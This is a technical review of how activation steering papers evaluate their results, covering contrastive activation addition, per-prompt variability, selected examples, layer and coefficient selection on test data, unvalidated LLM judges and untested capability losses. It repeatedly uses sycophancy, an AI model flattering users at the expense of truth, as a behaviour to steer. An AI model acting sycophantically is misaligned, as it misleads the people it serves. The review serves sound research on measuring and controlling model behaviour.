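# Evaluation shortcuts in activation steering papers

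## How activation steering works and what its evaluations try to show

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activations while it runs, leaving the weights learned in training unchanged. A researcher adds a vector to these activations to shift the output towards or away from a behaviour such as flattery, refusal or a preference for immediate reward. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers on steering and closely related methods, and noted that over 100 had come out within a year. Despite this volume of research, it is hard to say how well steering works, because the answer depends on what a paper measures and how its authors chose which results to report.

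### The residual stream and the steering equation

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text, picks one, appends it and repeats. To compute these probabilities, it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. In Llama 2 7B Chat, an open chat model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token alone, called the input embedding, and passes through 32 layers. Each layer uses the vectors at that position and earlier ones to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. McCormick (2025) describes the final vector as the input embedding plus a weighted sum of everything the layers contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, h.

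Since the layers only ever add, an experimenter can add something too:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, and the coefficient α sets how strongly the vector is applied and whether it pushes towards the behaviour (positive α) or away from it (negative α). The experimenter chooses a layer, a coefficient and the token positions where the vector is added, and one combination of these choices is an operating point. The addition affects the output in two ways, which *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes as separate terms. The stream carries αv directly to the output, and αv also changes the input to every later layer.

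It is not obvious why a single direction should represent something as loosely defined as sycophancy. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, collect a good deal of evidence for it, starting with word embeddings in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". They still call it a hypothesis, and they find much better support for the weak version (some concepts are directions) than for the strong one (all of them are). A steering vector may therefore fail because no single direction represents the behaviour.

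### From contrast pairs to a steered answer

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) is one of the simplest ways to obtain v. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The conference version lists the first author as Rimsky, so later papers cite the work as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).

Take sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. The method starts from multiple-choice questions in which one option matches the user's stated views. In one of them a user called Harjit, a Sikh, asks which of two statements the assistant agrees with more: (A) that living by the Guru Granth Sahib is essential for spiritual fulfilment, or (B) that Sikh teachings are a noble path but not the only one. The researchers run the model on this text twice, once ending in the answer (A) and once in (B),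 and record the activation at the answer letter each time. Everything before the letter is identical, so subtracting one activation from the other largely cancels whatever the model computed about Sikhism or the question format. What remains is partly sycophancy and partly the plain difference between the letters A and B, and that second part averages out if the sycophantic option is A about as often as B. Repeating the subtraction over N pairs (1,000 for sycophancy) and taking the mean gives the vector:

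v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ)

where a⁺ᵢ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour in pair i, and a⁻ᵢ the activation for the answer that does not.

Panickssery and colleagues rescale the vectors for their seven behaviours to the same length and add αv at layer 13, at every position after the user's prompt. When they presented the model with the opinion that people should eat only dessert, it called this a great idea with α = 2 but declined to recommend the diet with α = −2, citing sugar, calories and fat.

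The average effects are weaker than the dessert example suggests. On 50 multiple-choice test questions, adding the vector with α = 1 lowered the probability of the sycophantic option from 0.69 to 0.62, when it should have raised it, and subtracting the vector gave 0.54. Scores on free-text answers followed the intended order (0.26, 0.58 and 1.26 for α = −1, 0 and 1), but all were low on a scale that goes up to 10. Steering the same model for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, worked far better, with multiple-choice probabilities of 0.20, 0.64 and 0.91 for the same three values of α. These averages use half the coefficient of the dessert example, which may explain some of the difference between that example and the sycophancy averages.

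### The same coefficient is not the same dose

The model adds the steering vector v, multiplied by a coefficient α, to an activation. The lengths, or norms, of both the vector (written ‖v‖) and the activation vary. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that activation norms in GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, grow by about 4.5 per cent a layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a fivefold increase. Some of the other models they examined don't follow this pattern, and in a few the norm falls. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that norms also grow with model size, but that papers conventionally report coefficients in raw units. The same αv can therefore be large relative to the activation at an early layer and small at a late one, and its relative size can differ again in another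 model.

The remedy is to divide by the typical activation norm:

relative dose = ‖αv‖ / mean ‖h‖

with the mean taken over unsteered activations at the layer in question. If αv has norm 20 and the activations average 100, the relative dose is 0.2. At a layer where they average 400, the same vector and coefficient give 0.05. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, a study of CAA in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, reports this ratio alongside α. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds it into the steering equation by multiplying a vector of length one by α‖h‖, so that α already is the relative dose.

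One weakness of the ratio is that "typical" is a fair description only where norms cluster. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that they mostly do, with a standard deviation of no more than about 15 per cent of the mean beyond the first few layers of eight models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), however, found that norms varied much more in Google's Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen.

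Steering at the same strength relative to a layer's norm can still have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales the coefficient with the layer's norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The same grid of coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24, where coherence collapsed. The effect is also not proportional to the coefficient, α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* reports that the probability of the target concept, as estimated by a judge model, follows an S-curve as α grows, so doubling α may do almost nothing when α is small but a great deal when it is slightly larger.

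When Panickssery and colleagues searched for the best layer to steer, they used the same multiplier at every layer, and they acknowledge that this could have skewed the result.

### What papers measure

Multiple-choice evaluation is the cheap option. The model gets a question with lettered answers, and the score is the probability of the letter that matches the behaviour, averaged over questions. Raj uses only the raw scores z⁺ and z⁻ that the model gives the two options,

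p = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

and takes the change in average p from the unsteered model as the steering effect. Nobody has to interpret any text. But the formula discards all the probability that went to other tokens, so a model that would write rubbish if allowed to continue can still produce a respectable p.

Many papers also test open-ended generation, in which the steered model writes freely, because users read text. Results on these tests can differ from multiple-choice results. Raj chose layers and coefficients using multiple-choice data, then tested them on free text scored from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores moved in the intended directions, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 under negative steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Hallucination scores, however, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 under steering in either direction.

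The scorer of steered text is often an LLM judge, a second language model prompted with a rubric. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o-mini as the judge and have it score behaviour and fluency separately, because large coefficients frequently produce degenerate text. A judge can wrongly score such text as the target behaviour, for instance by counting nonsense as hallucination.

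Perplexity puts a number on damage to language modelling itself. The experimenter takes a passage of ordinary text, looks up the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Capability benchmarks similarly measure knowledge and reasoning. Many steering papers use MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Capability retention is the share of the unsteered model's performance on such unrelated tasks that remains after steering.

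These measurements use three sets of data. The experimenter builds the vector from the training data, then uses the validation data for the sweep, which means trying many layers and coefficients and picking an operating point. The test data stay out of both steps and provide the result reported in the paper. Raj splits the sycophancy examples into 900 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, and fixes the operating point before using the test set. Raj does not change it afterward, even if the test result is bad.

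### What "steering works" can mean

The weakest claim is that steering can change a behaviour at all, so one well-described example can support it if the paper includes the prompt, the operating point, and the output with and without steering. The dessert answers nearly meet this standard, but Panickssery and colleagues print the text for α = 2 and α = −2 without the unsteered answer. Readers can therefore see that the vector makes a difference, but not which of the two replies differs from what the model would have written without it.

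Interpretability researchers often want to show that a particular direction has a causal effect that other disturbances of the same size do not. Wehner and colleagues count this among the advantages of the approach, since steering a supposed representation tests whether it influences the output as expected. The evidence comes from comparing the direction with control directions. At 109 operating points, Raj compared the CAA vector with random vectors of equal norm and with vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels. CAA moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while the controls' effects stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that the direction plays a causal role, though, as Raj acknowledges, it does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour. The evidence would also hold even if steering were useless in practice.

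To claim that steering is reliable is to claim that it will work on prompts that haven't been tested. Supporting that claim requires measuring how often steering moves the output in the intended direction, by how much, and how often it moves the output the wrong way. Prompts where it moves the wrong way are called anti-steerable examples. A single example cannot provide these measurements, however well it is described, and ten hand-picked ones hardly help. An evaluation needs to score every prompt in a held-out set and report the spread as well as the mean, because an average gain of 0.1 could be 0.1 on every prompt, or 0.3 on half of them and −0.1 on the rest.

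The claim that matters most to anyone choosing a tool is that steering controls models better than the alternatives. Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, the forum post about CAA, say that it outperforms supervised finetuning and few-shot prompting (putting examples of the behaviour into the prompt) on sycophancy. In the CAA paper, whether steering beats finetuning depends on the measure. Finetuning Llama 2 7B Chat against sycophancy cut the probability of the sycophantic option from 0.69 to 0.29, while subtracting the steering vector cut it only to 0.54. On free text, steering did better, lowering the score from 0.58 to 0.26, while finetuning left it unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues also say that they did not optimise the finetuning and could not search all possible prompts, so the comparison may understate how well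 those methods can work. Wehner and colleagues favour steering in their survey, although prompting often matches or beats it when both are evaluated on the same tests.

### Four shortcuts

When authors print a few outputs that they chose themselves, these examples can show that steering is able to produce an effect, since one genuine case is enough. They can't show that it does so reliably, because the authors saw the outputs before choosing. They are also weaker evidence that the particular vector caused the effect if nobody searched a random vector's outputs for an equally striking case, and weaker evidence that steering works better than prompting or finetuning if the outputs from those methods weren't selected as generously.

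One shortcut is to choose the layer and steering coefficient using the same data that supply the reported score. The full sweep in Hundia and colleagues tests 110 settings (22 layers with five coefficients each) on 50 validation questions. An accuracy near one half on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of 110 such scores will tend to be partly luck. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Hundia and colleagues address the problem by reporting accuracy on 50 other questions. When researchers skip that step, they tend to overestimate the size of the effect, which weakens claims about reliability and comparisons with methods that had fewer settings to try. A large enough effect still shows that the behaviour changes, but the causal claim is safe only if the control directions went through the same search.

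**An unvalidated LLM judge** can undermine all of the claims, because they all rely on its scores. If the judge mistakes garbled text for hallucination, the score rises even though the model hasn't hallucinated. Even the claim that the behaviour moved may then be false, and readers can't tell without seeing the text. Control directions offer some protection, since a random vector that garbles the text equally would get the same inflated score. The judge's scores need to be checked against people's even when the experimental condition is hidden from it. Raj hid the condition from the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but lists the lack of a human check as a limitation.

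One shortcut is to leave losses in fluency and general capability unmeasured. If steering made a model more sycophantic and worse at everything else, the first two claims would still hold, but the comparative claim would not, since a rival that shifts the behaviour slightly less and breaks nothing may well be the better tool. The reliability claim would also suffer if "works" includes leaving a usable answer. A milder form of the shortcut is to measure the losses at gentler settings than those used for the printed examples. The CAA paper's MMLU table is for the 13-billion-parameter model at α = ±1, while its printed examples come from the 7-billion-parameter model at α = ±2.

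## What influential steering papers reported about their own evaluations

The simplest way to look for these shortcuts is to read how authors describe their own evaluations. If authors say they picked their examples, that is enough to confirm it, but their silence doesn't show whether they did, because authors who printed the first output they got may not have thought to mention it.

Three papers from 2023 are worth checking because much of the later work builds on them. The steered models included GPT2-XL, LLaMA and Llama 2, and the judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. Evaluation practices may have changed since then.

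One of the three is the CAA paper. Another is *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Activation Addition, a method that builds a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. To get a love–hate vector, for example, the method subtracts the model's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love". A later revision of the paper includes tests on Llama 3, a 2024 model.

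*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) aims to make a model's answers more truthful by steering its attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The method trains a small classifier on each head to tell true answers from false ones, selects the heads where the classifier does best, and shifts their outputs towards the average for true answers. The size of the shift is measured in standard deviations. The main test is TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

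| Paper | Choice of printed outputs | Data behind the layer and coefficient | Scorer | Fluency and capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues (Activation Addition) | Most compelling of the first three pairs, in the authors' opinion; one of 12 vectors left out; some failures printed | Grid search, usually over layers 6–24 and coefficients 3–20; no selection data named | Word counts; GPT-3.5 for topic; ready-made classifiers for toxicity and sentiment | Perplexity; similarity to the prompt; factual recall for one vector |
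| Li and colleagues (Inference-Time Intervention) | Answers to the full TruthfulQA set, with and without steering | 81 TruthfulQA questions for strength and number of heads; cross-validation for heads and directions | Two fine-tuned GPT-3 judges, plus a blind human check | Language-modelling loss; shift in next-token predictions; MMLU and two other question sets |
| Panickssery and colleagues (CAA) | No rule given in the main text | Layer: the same 50 questions per behaviour that supply the reported scores. Coefficient: a range narrowed after text quality fell | Option probabilities; GPT-4 for free text, with a spot check by the authors | 570 MMLU questions; TruthfulQA for the sycophancy vector; the authors' impression of text quality |

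### Printed examples

Turner and colleagues report that for each demonstration they generated three completions with steering and three without, then printed the pair they found most compelling. They left out one vector because its first three completions were unusually weak. They link to a notebook with all three completions for each entry.

Readers who know the selection rule can discount the examples accordingly. If steering produces a striking completion 30 per cent of the time, the chance of getting at least one in three tries is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. A table that shows the best of three tries can therefore consist mostly of successes even when most attempts fail.

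The choice of vectors probably matters more than the choice of completions. Turner and colleagues say they tried different prompt pairs to find ones that worked, but not how many they abandoned. They do report some failures. A vector built from "Love" without "Hate" left the model as insulting as before, and the wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced broken sentences. When they repeated their demonstrations on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, three vectors failed. One was meant to make the model angry, but the model completed "I think you're" with "a very lucky person".

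Li and colleagues avoided the problem by printing the steered and unsteered answers to each TruthfulQA question in their appendix. They sorted the questions by whether steering made the answer true, made it false or left its status unchanged, so readers can count the anti-steerable examples. Of 22 questions about superstitions, steering turned eight answers from false to true and none from true to false. Of 13 questions about advertising, it turned six answers true and two false. For one of those two, about which company makes the objectively best razor, the unsteered model declined to comment, while the steered model named Gillette and repeated its slogan.

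The full list also lets readers check the scoring, some of which is clearly wrong. One question describes an actress and asks for her surname, which is Love Hewitt. The unsteered model answered "Jennifer Lopez" and the steered model answered "Jennifer", which the scoring counts as a change from false to true. It does the same for an answer claiming that Salieri and Mozart were not contemporaries, although both were composers in Vienna at the same time. A few such errors don't invalidate an average over 817 questions, particularly if the scoring makes similar mistakes on unsteered answers. But readers would probably not have found them if the paper had printed only ten outputs.

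Panickssery and colleagues don't explain in the main text of the CAA paper how they chose which dessert answers to print. They do say that they sampled many free-text answers and saw a consistent change in the intended direction. That is only an impression, and the printed answers could be typical or unusually good. The averages are a better guide, although they are reported without any measure of spread, a gap that later re-tests of CAA addressed.

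### Which data set the operating point

Panickssery and colleagues call their 50 test questions for each behaviour "held-out", and they did not use them to construct the vector. But they ran their sweep over layers on these questions, picked layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter model because the effects were largest there and in adjacent layers, and then reported the layer 13 scores on the same questions. The questions were therefore not held out by the stricter definition, under which held-out data also play no part in choosing the layer.

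This probably doesn't inflate the results much. The same layer is used for all seven behaviours, so it could not be chosen to suit chance results on each one. The curves in the published sweep peak at similar layers, and the larger model's best layers are 14 and 15. The multiple-choice result for sycophancy also went in the wrong direction, which a separate search for each behaviour might well have prevented.

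The choice of coefficient is harder to assess. Panickssery and colleagues first tried a wider range, then narrowed it after both GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger values damaged the text. This was sensible, and they disclosed it. However, the main text doesn't report how much damage the rejected coefficients did, which would show how close the accepted ones are to the point where the text degrades.

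Li and colleagues separated their data more carefully. They used 81 questions to choose the number of heads and the strength of the shift. They learned the heads and directions from one half of the benchmark, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Because the two halves cover the whole benchmark, the final score seems to include the 81 tuning questions. This leak is small, since those questions set only two numbers and make up a tenth of the benchmark.

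A cleaner solution is to choose the layer on a different benchmark. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) did this when it used directions to classify answers as true or false from a model's activations, without steering. Before testing on TruthfulQA, it used 25 questions from ARC-Challenge to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true". Average accuracy over three Llama 2 models was 56.8 per cent with this method, 60.6 per cent when five generated examples replaced the 25 questions, and 60.7 per cent with six examples that were also used to find the direction.

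Five or six examples did as well as 25. A tiny validation set mostly makes the choice of layer noisy, which tends to lower the test score. It can't inflate the score, because the test questions weren't used to choose the layer. For anyone worried about overstatement, a small separate set is therefore safer than a large set that doubles as the test. These results are about reading representations, though, and Zou and colleagues warn that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it.

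In Activation Addition, Turner and colleagues give few details about how they chose their settings. They describe a simple grid search, acknowledge that this part of their account lacks complete statistics, and don't name the prompts on which they compared settings. They do publish a sweep over layers for the wedding vector. Steering at the best layer produced wedding-related words in over 90 per cent of completions, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. Luck in choosing among GPT2-XL's layers couldn't plausibly explain a gap that large. It could more easily explain the paper's smaller effects, such as a fall in Llama 3's toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108.

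### Who scored the text

Of the three papers, only the one by Li and colleagues describes a blind human check. TruthfulQA comes with two fine-tuned GPT-3 models, one to judge whether an answer is true and one to judge whether it is informative. People who didn't know which model had written an answer rated steered and unsteered answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Compared with the human ratings, the judge models labeled answers true slightly too often and informative slightly too rarely, with no visible bias toward steered or unsteered answers. The lack of visible bias matters most, because an error that affects both versions equally largely cancels out when they are compared. However, Li and colleagues report this result only in words, without a rate of agreement, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

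The paper's main score also multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't score well by answering every question with "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but not informative. In the answers the paper prints, the true share rose from 31.6 to 54.5 per cent, while the informative share fell from 96.7 to 93.3 per cent.

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free text, then looked through a sample of the ratings and found that they matched their own well. They don't say how many ratings they inspected or whether they knew which answers came from the steered model. They describe the scale as running from 1 to 10, but their table contains averages below 1, including some of 0.00, so either GPT-4 gave zeros or the description is wrong. This doesn't change the order of the conditions, but it makes the meaning of a low score less clear. They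 print their judge prompts in an appendix, where readers can check the scale.

Turner and colleagues mostly used existing tools, scoring toxicity with the public Perspective API and sentiment with the SiEBERT classifier. This meant nobody could adjust the scorers to make steering look good. For topics, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a text was related to the topic, yes or no. They report no comparison with human answers, though this question is much easier than rating sycophancy out of ten. For weddings, they counted words like "bride" and "honeymoon". The count itself needs no validation, but it can't distinguish a story about a wedding from a string of wedding words.

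### Capability tests away from the headline result

All three teams tested how steering affected capabilities, but their benchmark tests repeatedly covered a different configuration from the one that produced the result readers are likely to remember.

The paper on Activation Addition has the widest gap between the setup behind its main results and the setup used to test for side effects. Turner and colleagues got their main results, on toxicity and sentiment, by adding the love–hate vector to Llama 3 and to OPT, an older model from Meta. They tested general knowledge with the wedding vector in GPT2-XL, where it made almost no difference to how well the model filled in missing words in 29,774 factual sentences. That result provides very little evidence about the love–hate vector in a different model, and they add that they have not examined effects on reasoning. In the abstract, they nevertheless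 claim without qualification that the method preserves performance on off-target tasks.

The paper reports fluency for its main results, and steering made it considerably worse. Steering Llama 3 to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone raised the success rate from 0.417 to 0.669, but it also raised the text's perplexity, as measured by another model, from 6.09 to 15.2 and lowered its similarity to the prompt from 0.426 to 0.275. The paper acknowledges that its method makes fluency 1.5 to 3 times worse.

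Their comparison with rival methods on fluency needs more caution. For the sentiment task in OPT, the table gives a perplexity of 20.95 for Activation Addition, 50.9 for prompting and 67.1 for one version of PREADD, a method that adjusts the next-token probabilities directly. But Turner and colleagues took the figures for prompting and PREADD from an earlier paper, which sampled from all possible next tokens. They restricted their own sampling to the most likely tokens, which together held 30 per cent of the probability. This makes text more predictable, and so lowers its perplexity, whatever the steering method. The two papers also used different models to compute perplexity. Turner and colleagues disclose both differences. Unsteered OPT has a perplexity of 9.38 under the restricted sampling, and adding a prompt is unlikely to raise that more than fivefold by itself.

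Besides the mismatch already described between its MMLU test and its printed examples, the CAA paper reports MMLU scores that deserve scrutiny. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each of the 57 subjects, reduced the answers to two options and recorded the average probability of the correct one. This average was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, and they conclude that steering has no significant effect.

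With two options, however, chance is 0.5, so the unsteered model's score of 0.63 was only 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to 0.57, a loss of about a tenth of the score but nearly half of its margin above chance. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58. These are the two largest losses in the table, and they come from steering in the direction users would want, away from hallucination and sycophancy. A lower probability doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, because a model can become less confident and still prefer the right option. Without error bars, it is also unclear how much of the drop is noise.

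Li and colleagues did best on this count. They applied the settings they had tuned on TruthfulQA to three other question sets without further adjustment. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA improved on all of them, with MMLU accuracy rising from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent. They also report cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on ordinary web text. On Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, steering raised the combined truthfulness score from 51.5 to 74.0 per cent but worsened cross-entropy from 2.63 to 3.36. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity rose from about 14 to about 29.

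Li and colleagues describe such increases as relatively low. They look small on the logarithmic scale, but doubling a model's uncertainty about ordinary text is not a small change. The paper gives no MMLU score for steered Vicuna or for steered Alpaca, the model behind the figures in its abstract. LLaMA's multiple-choice scores went up while its language modelling got worse, which shows that one kind of test can't replace another.

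General advice at the time did little to encourage such tests. Zou and colleagues proposed testing whether activity along a direction predicts the concept it supposedly represents, whether stimulating or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour, whether removing it harms that behaviour and whether restoring it brings the behaviour back. These are demanding tests of whether someone has found the right direction, but a vector could pass all four and still make the model much worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.

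### How common the shortcuts are

Three well-known papers aren't enough to estimate how common evaluation shortcuts are across the field. They may be better than average because they drew more scrutiny, or worse because they came before any conventions existed.

The appendix to the survey by Wehner and colleagues gives statistics on which models researchers use, how many samples they need and how many papers have appeared, but not on how researchers chose their examples or which data they used to set the operating point. The survey concludes that steering tends not to degrade capabilities strongly. One of the five papers it cites for this is the CAA paper, so part of the support comes from that paper's two-option MMLU table. But the survey also lists maintaining general capabilities among the things that must improve before the methods are usable in practice. Bartoszcze and colleagues likewise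 name performance loss as a risk of steering, but this doesn't show how often researchers test for it.

No one seems to have systematically counted these reporting practices, so the prevalence of the four shortcuts is unknown. Even a careful count of published statements would leave a wide range. If 10 of 100 papers reported choosing their best examples, 20 ruled it out and 70 didn't mention it, the true share with selected examples could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Narrowing that range would take the authors' code and complete outputs, or answers from the authors. Until then, claims about "most papers" rest on the judgement of researchers who know the literature. The same is true of the complaint by the steering researchers Braun and colleagues that many papers skip or understate degradation.

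## Selected examples compared with results on every prompt

Selected examples can mislead readers about how often steering works. Suppose one method succeeds on 10 per cent of prompts and researchers try it on 20. If the prompts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. For a better method that succeeds on half of all prompts, the chance is almost 100 per cent. One success picked from 20 attempts is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely with the better method, which gives readers almost no help in telling the two apart. A success on a single prompt drawn at random would be five times as likely with the better method.

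Printing more examples doesn't solve the problem, because authors can also try more prompts. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 10 per cent, they will find at least five successes about 98 per cent of the time, which is enough to fill a table. How much this matters in practice depends on how often steering fails, and finding that out requires scoring every prompt.

### Scoring each question separately

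Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that they were the first to analyse how the effect of steering varies between examples. They applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets. Most came from a collection of questions that a language model wrote about a chatbot's opinions and dispositions. They used 40 per cent of each dataset to build the vector, 10 per cent to choose the layer and 50 per cent for testing.

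For each test question they took the raw scores that the model gives the two answers and subtracted one from the other:

m = z⁺ − z⁻

They computed m at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. With a slope of 1, raising the coefficient by one multiplies the odds of the intended answer over the other by about 2.7. A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

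On every dataset, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. Most slopes clustered around a high median on the datasets where steering worked best, such as one about accepting neutral changes to the model's goals. On datasets where steering worked badly, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, the slopes often split into two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. Almost half of the questions were anti-steerable on several datasets.

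The answer letters are part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters, and the words Yes and No, in the training data to cancel their effect, but the vectors still worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter or word. The letter that worked better varied between datasets. They call this steerability bias, to distinguish it from a model's ordinary tendency to favour one letter. That tendency shifts m by the same amount with and without steering, so subtracting it does not change the slope.

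An average can hide this. Suppose a vector's effect on the behaviour contributes 0.5 to the slope, and the letter of the intended answer adds 1 if it is B and subtracts 1 if it is A. If the intended answers are split evenly, half the questions have a slope of 1.5 and the other half have a slope of −0.5. The average of 0.5 looks respectable, although steering backfires on half the questions. An author who picked the best examples would take them all from the B half, and might never notice that the letters affected the results.

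The letters and the Yes/No wording explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others. A badly chosen layer is unlikely to be the cause. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep on the datasets with the worst results, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used.

The share of anti-steerable questions counts a tiny push in the wrong direction the same as a large one, and such a push may not change which answer the model picks. This makes it a poor measure of how many users would see a worse answer, though it is a good measure of whether the vector does what its name suggests.

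### Why some behaviours steer more reliably than others

If the training prompts caused the unreliability, better prompts should produce a more reliable vector. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven types of prompt on 36 datasets of the same kind. The standard CAA prompt ends with the answer letter filled in. The other six added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, with or without the filled-in letter. Braun and colleagues built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others in Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared m at a coefficient of 1 with m without steering.

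All seven prompt types moved m in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best. But m moved the wrong way on about a third of all test questions. That share ranged from 29 to 43 per cent across prompt types and from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets, so the behaviour mattered much more than the prompt.

Braun and colleagues then looked for a property of the training data that would predict this variation. CAA's steering vector is an average of activation differences, so it resembles each of them if they point in roughly the same direction, but may resemble very few if they scatter. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Datasets whose activation differences agreed more closely with the steering vector had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

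A related measure is how well the vector separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two groups' means and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projected groups and σ₊² and σ₋² their variances. A high d′ means that the groups barely overlap. It also went with larger effects and fewer failures. Researchers can compute both measures before they steer anything, which makes them a cheap warning that a behaviour will steer badly. But they describe a dataset as a whole, so they can't tell a user which prompts will fail.

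*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's (2025) master's thesis, describes these experiments at greater length and adds details that matter when reading printed examples. On the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of questions were still anti-steerable, depending on the prompt type. On the six least steerable, around half were, and for some prompt types even the average effect was negative. More training data of the same kind would probably not have helped, since on most datasets vectors built from 150 pairs already pointed in nearly the same direction as those built from 500.

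The thesis also compares the prompt types question by question. The datasets that were easy to steer were largely the same across prompt types, but the easy questions overlapped much less. Vectors built from five worked examples tended to succeed on questions where many of the others failed. Whether a question is anti-steerable therefore depends partly on how the vector is built, and a successful example printed in a paper may depend on an arbitrary detail of that process.

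Braun argues that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but one piece of evidence for it is weaker than it looks. On a dataset where the two groups overlapped along the steering vector, other methods found directions that separated them completely. Braun fitted these directions to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, then checked the separation on the same activations. With so many more dimensions than data points, some direction will almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. To show that the model represents the behaviour along one of those other directions, Braun would need to check the separation on new activations.

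### From answer letters to sentences

All of these counts come from multiple-choice questions, which users rarely ask a chatbot. The format can greatly affect the answer, as one example from *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* shows. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed two options, the model chose the one that authorised the change. When they asked the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

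That is itself a selected example, so it shows that the formats can disagree but not how often they do. In Raj's free-text results, sycophancy moved as intended but hallucination did not, which suggests that the example isn't an isolated case.

Pres and colleagues argued that evaluations of steering should have four properties that were often missing:

- They should use open-ended text, because that is where people will apply steering.
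- They should take account of the probabilities behind the text, because one output can hide how close the model came to writing something else.
- They should allow comparison between behaviours, which a count of wedding words, for instance, does not.
- They should compare the steered model with the unsteered one, particularly on prompts where the unsteered model doesn't already show the behaviour.

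They concede that most existing measures already met the last of these.

Their example for the second property shows that a single output can also make steering look worse than it is. They steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. It chose to wait, but the word that committed it to waiting, "latter", had a probability of 0.39, the same as "immediate". "Immediate", "shorter", "short" and similar words together had more than half of the probability, so a different random seed could have made the printed example a success instead of a failure. Without steering, hardly any of the likely words were short-sighted.

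To avoid depending on such accidents, Pres and colleagues measure the likelihood of prewritten text instead of having the steered model write its own. For each behaviour, they use 50 open-ended prompts, each with two continuations written by GPT-4, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. They compute the log-likelihood of every continuation with and without steering, then rescale each set of values using the average of the values for the most likely unwanted continuation and the least likely wanted one. They then focus on the continuations where the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour is weakest, since steering can add little where that preference is already strong. This gives the average rise for wanted continuations and the average fall for unwanted ones, both of which should be positive.

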